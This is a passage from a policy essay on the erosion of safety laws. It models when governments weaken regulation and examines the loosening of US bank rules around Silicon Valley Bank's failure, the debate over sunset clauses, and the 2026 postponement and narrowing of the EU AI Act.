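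Abiri thinks the benefit of deregulation is mostly an illusion. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any extra speed would give only a brief lead. But a worried government could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because when the gap is so narrow, even a short delay might lose the lead.

He also argues that good rules attract investment. He cites a Bank for International Settlements study that found a 15% increase in funding for financial start-ups in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. He also cites 80% growth in European AI investment. Both are weak evidence that strict rules attract investment. Sandboxes often relax some rules, and European investment grew during a worldwide AI boom, before most of the AI Act's duties applied.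 The more modest claim that companies prefer clear rules to unclear ones is easier to defend. It is also an argument against frequent revisions, including those meant to help industry.

Companies can't always escape a law by moving. The AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a European start-up gains little by relocating to Texas if it still wants European customers. The greater risk is that foreign companies launch their products late in Europe or not at all. Competition between countries should therefore put more pressure on laws that apply where AI is developed than on laws that apply where it is sold. But a government may weaken either kind of law if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the law is doing the country too much harm.

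### A simple model

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It extends the earlier comparison between a duty's benefit and its weighted cost. Here S is the safety value that the government sees in a law, g is the law's cost to growth, and w is again the weight on that cost. The new term, K, is the political cost of changing the law, such as the time, votes and embarrassment involved, in the same units as S. The legislature passes the law if w × g is less than S. Later, the government weakens it if

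w × g − S > K.

Suppose S is 8 and g is 10.

| Situation | w | Growth cost still to come | w × g − S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature votes on the law | 0.7 | 10 | −1 | The law passes |
| Competitiveness turn, before companies have spent anything | 1.3 | 10 | 5 | The law survives only if K is at least 5 |
| Competitiveness turn, after companies have spent half the cost | 1.3 | 5 | −1.5 | The law survives even if K is 0 |

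The last row depends on the fact that weakening a law saves companies only the compliance costs they haven't yet paid. At w = 1.3, the law is safe without any political protection once companies have paid about 38% of the total cost.

Coate and Morris show more formally how past spending can keep a policy in place. In their model, a firm can move into a government-subsidised sector, and each move in or out costs s. A firm already in the sector is willing to pay 2s more to keep the subsidy than a firm outside would pay to obtain it, because the firm inside has already paid s to enter and would have to pay s again to leave. If moving costs nothing, the effect disappears.

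This is only an analogy, because their firm benefits from the policy, whereas a safety law usually costs companies money. It works best for one-off spending, such as redesigning a product or setting up a testing laboratory. If a company has to pay for new tests on every model, most of the cost is always still to come, so past compliance does much less to protect the requirement.

In the model, a law appears most exposed to weakening after it passes but before it applies. Companies still face most of the cost, so they have a strong reason to lobby, and the public hasn't yet seen any benefit. Companies' expectations can increase the risk because they can be self-fulfilling. Suppose K is 3 and w has risen to 1.3. If companies expect the law to survive, they spend half the cost in advance, and it survives. If they expect the government to weaken it, they spend nothing, the net gain from weakening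 it is 5, and the government weakens it.

Jordan Ragusa found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment, which doesn't fit this model neatly. This may be partly because majorities take time to lose power and partly because he counted repealed provisions rather than postponed duties. The model therefore supports a narrower prediction: if a government turns to competitiveness, it will weaken laws that don't yet apply more than similar laws that companies already follow.

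### When only the priorities change

Suppose w rises from 0.7 to 1.3 because voters change their minds at an election, while S stays at 8 and g at 10. If the new government weakens the law, that counts as erosion but isn't obviously illegitimate.

Suppose the order were reversed, and a government with w = 1.3 refused to pass the law, lost an election, and was replaced by one with w = 0.7, which passed it on the same evidence. Few supporters of the law would call that illegitimate. If a change in voters' priorities can justify passing the law, it can also justify weakening it.

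There are two reasons for more caution. First, the danger may fall on people who had no vote, such as foreigners or later generations. A majority has less right to risk their safety than its own, although some of those people would also share in the growth. Second, w in the model is the government's weight, which may differ from the voters' because lobbyists can persuade ministers without persuading anyone else.

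A revision is therefore easiest to defend when the government tells voters that it is accepting more risk in exchange for more growth. If it calls the same amendment a technical simplification, voters can't judge whether the growth is worth the risk. Even honest revisions become wasteful if governments keep reversing one another, because companies may have to pay to set up compliance again each time the law returns. Companies that complied promptly also lose out to those that waited, so all of them have a reason to wait next time.

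### What the model leaves out

The model has a single K, but the political cost of weakening a law depends on how the government does it. Suppose w × g − S is 5, and K is 6 for repeal but only 2 for a postponement. The government won't repeal the law, because 5 is less than 6. But a postponement that removes half of the law's remaining cost and half of its benefit is worth 2.5, which is more than 2, so the government postpones the law. Raising the political cost of repeal may therefore only lead opponents to weaken the law in a less visible way.

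The model also represents the government as one person with one set of weights, but a finance ministry and a safety regulator may disagree about every number. Lobbying can change several of these numbers at once by making the growth cost look larger and the safety value smaller.

Most importantly, S can rise. Reddy argues that a focusing event, such as the demonstration of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, can overcome the usual delay between harm and regulation. The incidents of summer 2026 also led members of both major American parties to propose safety measures. In the model, when w is 1.3 and K is 0, an incident that raised S from 8 to 13 would be just enough to save the law. But if public attention fades as Downs described, S may have fallen again by the time the legislature votes on an amendment.

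## Crisis, statute and rollback in US bank regulation

US bank regulation has already gone through a full cycle of disaster, strict law and loosening in the name of growth. A large bank failure then tested the looser rules. This is the best-documented case of its kind in any safety regime.

In 2008, several of the largest American financial firms collapsed or needed a public rescue, and a deep recession followed. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to write stricter rules for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly). They also required stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined downturn, and a plan for winding the group down if it failed.

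### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised the main threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could still apply any of those standards to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it thought them necessary. Russo (2023) notes in *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that two-thirds of the Senate voted for the act. Republicans held only 51 of the 100 seats, so many Democrats must have joined them. Dodd-Frank had passed the Senate with 60 votes, so the loosening had broader support there than the original law.

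Even Barney Frank, the Democrat who steered Dodd-Frank through the House, thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. By then he had a personal interest, as a director of Signature Bank, which was growing towards that size. But the argument had some merit, because Russo cites a 2014 International Monetary Fund analysis that found larger banks tended to borrow more heavily and have more complicated structures. Legislators didn't have that study in 2010, so it counts as new information about which banks were dangerous.

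The size of the increase is harder to justify. Congress raised the threshold fivefold, from $50 billion to $250 billion. The American economy grew by a little under 40% in cash terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace with it would have reached about $70 billion.

The regulators then loosened the rules further. In 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, with the lightest rules for most of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. One of the main changes was to the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the money it would expect to lose in a month of stress. Previously, banking groups with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure had to meet the full ratio. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, by bankregblog, explains that other groups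 above $50 billion had to meet a version set at 70%. After 2019, a bank in the lightest category was exempt from both versions unless it relied on at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which comes mostly from financial markets rather than ordinary depositors. Congress had allowed this change but hadn't required it.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $70 billion at the end of 2019 to $209 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

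On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. Signature Bank, with Barney Frank still on its board, failed two days later.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review that April, led by Michael Barr, Biden's appointee as vice chair for supervision. The review first blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the ones they found. Looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision, it found, had made effective supervision harder. But the review did not blame the collapse on the looser rules. regreport.info's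 *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes it as saying that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The rollback's clearest harm was to delay stress tests. SVB would have faced its first supervisory stress test in 2020 under the earlier rules, according to the Federal Reserve. The 2019 rules, with their long transition periods, pushed that test to 2024, a year after the bank failed.

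### What the liquidity figures show

The liquidity coverage ratio is

liquid assets ÷ expected net outflow over 30 days of stress,

and a bank subject to the full rule needs at least 100%. Federal Reserve staff calculated that SVB would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. It would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February.

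The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, reached the opposite conclusion four days after the bank closed, in a post that JD Supra lists under the title "Silicon Valley Bank Would Have Passed The Liquidity Coverage Ratio Requirement". Less than two weeks later, the institute's Bill Nelson gave two estimates, and SVB passed on only one. Greg Feldberg of Yale calculated that SVB would have failed.

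| Estimate of SVB's full ratio | Expected 30-day outflow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, December 2022 | roughly $85 billion, implied by the shortfall | 91% |
| Federal Reserve, February 2023 | roughly $80 billion, implied by the shortfall | 83% |
| Nelson, lower outflow | $52 billion | 101% |
| Nelson, higher outflow | $70 billion | 75% |
| Feldberg | $71 billion | 75% |

The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how much money depositors would withdraw and which assets count. Securities backed by government-sponsored mortgage agencies can make up no more than 40% of the liquid assets counted in the ratio, and SVB held a lot of them. Clifford Chance's *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023) notes that the bank could easily have exchanged some for long-dated Treasury bonds, which are not capped. This would have improved its ratio but left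 it exposed to rising interest rates.

Russo, the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues that meeting the requirement wouldn't have helped. Depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw $142 billion in two days, twice what Feldberg estimated for a month, so SVB would have needed a ratio of 200%. With the outflow implied by the Federal Reserve's February figures, the ratio needed would be about 175%, still far above any requirement. The missing $14 billion would have covered only a third of the first day's withdrawals.

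That part of Russo's argument is convincing, but his claim that a 100% ratio would have cut SVB's risk of running out of liquid assets by "less than 1%" is misleading. He models the bank's deposits using growth rates since 2001, then assumes a quarter with no growth and four times the usual variance. Under these assumptions, the risk at a 75% ratio is only about 0.7%, so no rule could reduce it by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Raising the ratio to 100% would cut it to about 0.02%, eliminating nearly all of it. Under the same model, the chance of the run that actually happened is practically zero, so the model is a poor guide to runs.

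Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, blames SVB's failure on insufficient capital, but the old capital rules would also have left the bank's main capital ratio well above the required 7%. SVB would have had to subtract losses on some of its unsold bonds, which would have cut the ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. The ratio would not have fallen further because the old rules ignored losses on bonds that the bank said it would hold until they matured.

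All these calculations take SVB's balance sheet as it was, but the bank might have behaved differently under the old, stricter rules. It would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and show that it could turn its assets into cash. It might have raised capital in 2021, when investors were still keen. It might also have cut its foreign business to below $10 billion, in which case it would have faced only the 70% version of the ratio, which it would probably have met. The figures show that the old rules wouldn't have saved SVB on the day of the run, but not whether it would have reached that day in the same condition.

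### Whose fault was the supervision?

Defenders of the 2018 act say that the bank would have failed under either set of rules because of poor management and supervision. A stricter ratio would have given supervisors one more warning, but they already knew about many of the bank's problems. They issued six findings about its liquidity management in late 2021 and three about its governance and risk controls in May 2022, but took no public enforcement action.

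If Barr is right, though, poor supervision isn't a separate explanation, because the rollback had made supervisors less willing to act. The evidence for that effect is weaker than the liquidity figures. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called the conclusions about it the review's most interesting and most "nebulous".

In September 2026, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, released the first findings of another review, which she had commissioned from the consulting firm Starling. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that, according to the review, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. The review blamed confusion over who could decide and a long-standing fear of acting without certainty, and it cleared the 2018 changes. Senator Elizabeth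 Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". She had earlier called for an investigation into the choice of Starling because of the firm's links to Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 rules.

Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the new findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they add less evidence than a new investigation would. Neither Barr nor Bowman was a neutral sponsor, because Barr wanted tighter rules and Bowman was already loosening them. The 2018 act and the rules that followed probably weakened SVB and gave supervisors less reason to intervene early, but no one has shown that they caused its failure.

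### The rules in 2026

The failure led regulators to try to tighten the rules. In July 2023, they proposed raising large banks' capital by around 19%, according to cash.ch's *Grossbanken müssen laut Fed künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten*, and the industry fought the plan hard. In March 2026, they replaced it with proposals to reduce requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) puts the cuts at 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for other large ones and 7.8% for smaller ones. Barr cast the Federal Reserve board's only vote against the proposals. The new rules were still not final on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

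One provision would instead tighten the rules by requiring some large regional banks to count unrealised losses on their bonds, a change that CryptoSlate links directly to SVB.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has finished changing its stress tests. It will now average their results over two years and ask for comments on its scenarios and models every year. The Fed also plans to raise the asset thresholds again. According to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026), some requirements would start near $150 billion instead of $100 billion, and the strictest tier near $1 trillion instead of $700 billion. Bowman has since confirmed that the board will consider adjusting thresholds for inflation and growth every five years. Unlike the 2018 increase, the planned increase is close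 to what economic growth would justify, although it starts from the higher thresholds of 2019. SVB, at $209 billion, would still have been above the lower of the two planned thresholds.

Supervision is changing as well. According to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, Bowman has cut staff and told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of procedural faults. She is also replacing supervision by twelve regional banks with five regions, each under one accountable leader. Examiners now send senior officials monthly reports on unresolved concerns. Clearer responsibility would address a failure in the SVB case, but fewer staff could make the next such case harder to spot.

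Bowman justifies the capital cuts partly by growth, although she has no competitiveness objective like the one British law gives financial regulators. She also argues that excessive requirements push lending from banks to less regulated firms. Getlen (2026) reports in *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks’ Capital Requirements* that these firms accounted for about half of new American construction lending by January 2026. A strict bank rule prevents less harm than it seems to if it only moves the risk to these firms.

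### Should laws written in a crisis expire?

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas normally opponents need one to repeal it. Several AI laws contain a review clause, which is milder because the law stays in force if nobody acts on the review.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes the best-known case for sunset clauses in financial law. Her "iron law" holds that legislators pass major financial laws during crises, when they know little about what went wrong. They adopt ready-made solutions that often don't fit the problem, and American checks and balances then make the mistakes hard to undo. As a result, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues, regulation only increases.

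She proposes that such laws expire after five or six years. Congress would set criteria in the original statute, and a panel of independent experts would judge the rules against them, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018). In a passage quoted in Blackman's *Regulating After Crises* (2011), she claims only that the idea could reduce errors "at least at the margin".

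John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, describes a different pattern, the "regulatory sine curve". A crisis lets a determined politician pass a reform. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), he calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because limits on risk can reduce lending and cost jobs. On this view, a sunset clause would let organised industry decide whether a law is renewed, at a time when everyone else had stopped paying attention.

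The two agree that crises produce financial laws. Romano (2024) tested this and found that crises are associated with legislation, and that laws passed after them have a significantly different regulatory effect from laws passed in calmer times. That effect isn't necessarily worse. Olson's logic suggests another reason for the timing. The people who benefit from costly new rules are scattered, so such rules rarely pass without a scandal or crisis, as the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* points out. A good law might therefore need a crisis too, and if it expired in a quiet year, supporters might have to wait for the next one to restore it.

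The disagreement comes down to which mistake is more likely and more costly. Let q be the chance that a law is good, B the loss if a good law disappears, and C the loss if a bad one stays. Suppose a sunset clause makes a bad law less likely to stay by d, and a good law more likely to disappear by e. The clause is worth having if

(1 − q) × C × d > q × B × e.

With the invented values q = 0.6, B = C = 100, d = 0.4 and e = 0.3, the left side is 16 and the right side is 18, so the clause does slightly more harm than good. Romano needs d to be large, meaning that bad laws would otherwise persist and legislators would use the expiry date to sort good laws from bad. Coffee needs e to be large, meaning that industry would dominate the renewal. He also has to assume that most crisis laws are worth keeping, because otherwise losing them wouldn't matter much.

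Dodd-Frank's history fits Coffee's account better than Romano's. Congress substantially narrowed the law after eight years, so it was easier to revise than Romano's ratchet implies. Coffee (2018) observed that American financial policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, and that stress testing, perhaps the act's most useful part, had "predictably" been rolled back. The capital increase proposed after SVB disappeared in less than three years. Romano could fairly reply that most of Dodd-Frank is still in force, and that the $50 billion threshold lasted for years after even Frank thought it too low.

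With a five- or six-year sunset, Dodd-Frank would have expired in 2015 or 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and Obama was president. His power to veto a repeal wouldn't have let him stop the law from expiring. Romano's expert panel might have helped, but the reviews of SVB suggest it would be hard to find one that both parties trusted.

### What carries over to AI

Legislators passed most AI safety laws before any disaster, so Romano's account of panicked lawmakers fits these laws less well, even allowing for the alarm after ChatGPT. Her point about poor information fits them better, because Congress in 2010 could at least study the banks that had failed, while legislators drafting AI laws had to guess what a failure would look like. That is a good reason to revise AI laws as evidence arrives, but a weak reason to give them a fixed expiry date, since they may expire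 before the evidence is available.

Coffee's curve, which starts at a peak of public anger and then falls, also needs adjusting for AI laws. They started without a comparable peak, and public concern has grown since, so attention may still be rising when opponents try to weaken them. But the laws' supporters can't point to a past catastrophe that the laws are meant to keep from happening again. If a disaster comes, a law already in force would give legislators a regulator and some records to draw on, so they would know more than Congress did in 2008.

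A fixed dollar threshold in banking law covers more banks as the economy grows, so bankers can plausibly say that the law has become stricter without being amended. A computing threshold in AI law also covers more models as companies spend more on training, but the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model can also change, so raising the threshold might exempt dangerous models along with harmless ones.

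Of the lessons from bank regulation, the danger of slow phase-ins applies most directly to AI. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, while the rules allowed several years before its first stress test. AI companies can grow at least as fast, so a new one could become dangerous before the end of a transition period that looks reasonable for an established industry.

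## Postponement and narrowing of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was also phased in slowly, which left time to amend it. The largest group of its duties was due to apply on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed those duties and narrowed several others.

### The Act as passed in 2024

The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and, in most cases, using AI to read employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk systems but puts duties on their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Some high-risk systems stand alone and help make sensitive decisions, such as those about job applicants, pupils, borrowers or asylum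 seekers. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. They have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for that risk, reduce it, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

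Legislators staggered the dates on which the Act's rules would apply. The prohibitions and a duty to make staff competent in AI applied from February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later. These high-risk rules were the part of the Act that mattered to most companies, and they had not yet started to apply when the EU turned to competitiveness.

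### Eight months from proposal to law

The amendment is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU usage, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once, usually to cut paperwork. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, presents the amendment as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. It also gives a more practical reason, that technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late and governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise those systems. The Commission did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare.

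The Commission published the amendment alongside changes to EU data and cybersecurity law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split off the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of negotiation.

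By then the deadline was putting pressure on anyone who disliked the deal to accept it. If Parliament had rejected the deal, the high-risk duties would have applied in August without the standards in place, and many companies would probably have been in breach from the first day.

Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens cast 373 of the 423 votes in favour. Three groups further to the right made up 135 of the abstentions, and the Left cast more than half of the votes against.

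Much the same centrist parties had passed the AI Act in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46. Voters had elected a new Parliament since then, but the amendment didn't depend on a new majority. If this was coalition drift, it was mostly parties changing position. French members were an exception, with only 7 of the 73 who voted supporting the deal. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that even the French delegations from Renew and the Socialists largely abstained.

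The member governments gave their approval on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

### What changed

The legislators restored some protections that the Commission's proposal would have removed, but also narrowed parts of the Act that the proposal had left unchanged.

| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
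| High-risk AI in products | Duties apply from 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | No change | Equivalent duties move to machinery law |
| Systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk | The provider must register them | No registration | Registration with less detail |
| Sensitive personal data for correcting bias | High-risk providers may use it where strictly necessary | Other providers and users may too, where necessary | Other providers and users may too, where strictly necessary |
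| Staff competence in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | The Commission and governments encourage companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

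The change for machinery is the largest cut in the Act's direct reach. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makers of AI-enabled machines no longer have to follow the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this fully and on time, machinery makers will have the same duties under a different law. But those duties now depend on rules the Commission hasn't yet written and can later change without a new statute. Parliament and national governments can block such rules but can't amend them.

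The Commission has a similar task for other products. By August 2027, it must identify cases where product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and limit the Act's duties in those cases. The amendment forbids the Commission from lowering the overall level of protection, so disputes will be about what counts as equivalent protection.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on someone's hand would meet this definition, but software that predicts lift calls to shorten waiting times normally would not. AI whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component whatever its purpose, so the change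 is narrower than it first appears.

Mid-sized companies got some of the relief that small ones already had, including simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Most companies that breach the high-risk duties face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For mid-sized companies, the maximum is now the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €150 million faces at most €4.5 million instead of €15 million. The lower cap doesn't apply to fines for prohibited practices.

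As a compromise, the final law keeps but weakens companies' duty on AI literacy, the Act's term for staff competence. The Commission had proposed removing the duty altogether. Companies no longer have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level, which will make it hard for a regulator to prove a breach.

### What the legislators restored and added

The dispute over registration matters for enforcement. A provider can decide that its own system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The Commission's proposal would still have required the provider to document this judgement and hand it over on request. But an authority can't request a document about a system it doesn't know exists, and a public register helps it find such systems. The final law keeps the register but drops two of the details providers must enter, including a short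 summary of why the system isn't high-risk. Outsiders will be able to see who has claimed an exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is sound.

Companies sometimes need sensitive personal data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, to find out whether a system treats one group worse than another. The proposal would have let many more companies use such data whenever this was "necessary". Parliament and the governments accepted the wider permission but restored the requirement that the use be "strictly necessary". They also kept the proposal's condition that companies may use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough.

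The new prohibition was added to a law otherwise meant to reduce regulatory burdens. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects it to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that users had prompted to alter photographs so that people appeared undressed. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them because the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The ban probably made the package easier for the centre-left to support.

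Legislators wrote the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, into the statute, although the Commission had wanted to define many of them later in its own implementing rules. The AI Office can now enter company premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the companies it supervises. Future commissioners can choose not to use these powers, but they can't remove them unless legislators amend the statute.

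### Why the dates became fixed

Under the proposal, the duties would have applied a set period after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available. If it had decided this in January 2027, the duties on stand-alone systems would have applied that July, five months earlier than they now will. Without a decision, the duties would still have applied on the final dates.

The plan rested on the sound principle that companies shouldn't have to meet technical requirements before anyone has explained them. But it made preparation harder, because a company couldn't know whether its deadline was six months away or eighteen. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could add complexity. The plan would also have let the Commission decide when the rules began, while it was under pressure to lighten them. Mondaq's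 *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament accepted a delay but refused to link it to a Commission decision.

In return for this certainty, the legislators accepted the latest dates that the proposal would have allowed. Fixed dates also don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. Under the amendment's preamble, the Commission should have support in place "in due time", but preambles don't create binding duties. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on stand-alone systems apply. If this guidance or the standards are late, companies will be able to make the same case for a delay that they made in 2025.

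### A delay that outlasts itself

The Act has always exempted high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The main exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption has no end date for other systems, so postponing the start of the duties also exempts more systems.

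The amendment clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type of system, not single copies. A company that lawfully sells one copy before the starting date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. A software company could therefore sell one copy in November 2027 and go on selling the same version to employers across Europe for years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies launch 100 new types of stand-alone high-risk system a month and sell each for five years without a significant redesign. The 16-month delay exempts 1,600 types that the Act would otherwise have covered for 60 months each, a loss of 96,000 months of coverage. On average, a type launched during the delay is on sale for eight months before the delay ends, so only 12,800 of those months fall within the delay. The other 87% come later, when the duties apply to newly launched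 types but not to these.

The result depends heavily on how often companies significantly redesign their systems. If they do so every year, less than 40% of the loss comes after the delay ends. AI software changes fast, which suggests that many exemptions will be short. But the rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes or describe them as minor, and some may put off a safety improvement because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

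The amendment delays the duties on AI in products by one year, from 2027 to 2 August 2028, but on its natural reading it moves the cut-off for exempting systems already on sale by two years. The 2024 Act exempted only systems that were on sale before 2 August 2026, whereas the amendment ties the cut-off to the date the duties apply.

### Necessity, retreat or cosmetics

The argument that a delay was unavoidable is based on how late the standards were. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and the regulator may disagree. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed that date by a wide margin. Legislators didn't know in 2024 that this would happen, so it was new information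 about how hard it would be to comply on time.

The late standards justify some delay, but perhaps not the one legislators adopted. The Act allowed the Commission to adopt its own technical specifications if standards failed to appear. Legislators could also have let the duties apply while suspending fines, or removed the indefinite exemption for older systems in return for the extra time. The authorities also caused some of the lateness themselves, and letting officials postpone a law because they haven't prepared for it gives them less reason to prepare. Governments were slow to appoint regulators, and the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk.

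Late standards also explain the other cuts poorly. The EU adopted its machinery law in 2023, a year before the AI Act, so legislators already knew that the two would overlap. Relief for mid-sized companies is unrelated to missing standards. The Commission defended its proposal by saying that it didn't change which systems the Act covered or what requirements they had to meet. The final law changed both, again without an impact assessment.

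Critics saw the amendment as Europe "caving in to Big Tech" (Reuters, 2026). In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then in November proposed a delay of up to 16 months. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes the amendment as part of an agenda to boost competitiveness. But "Big Tech" is a misleading label for the companies that benefited. The companies that called for the pause were European, and the relief for machinery helps manufacturers more than it helps Google or OpenAI. American technology companies lost ground in one respect, because the AI Office gained direct supervision of many systems that they build on their own models.

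*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". White & Case similarly advised clients that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work ahead. If Raposo is right, companies will still have to comply with a flawed law, only a little later. The Commission's own figures give her some support. It estimated that its proposal could save €297–433 million, less than one euro per EU resident. The estimate leaves out benefits that the Commission couldn't quantify, but it is small for a measure meant to restore Europe's competitiveness.

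The evidence best supports a mixed verdict. The postponement began as a response to a real problem, but legislators made it longer than was clearly needed to address that problem and set no end date for the exemption for older systems. The new definition of "safety component" is mostly a clarification. Relief for mid-sized companies slightly weakens the Act, because it reduces deterrence to promote growth without new evidence about risk. Whether the changes for machinery also weaken the Act depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

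### Liability and sustainability

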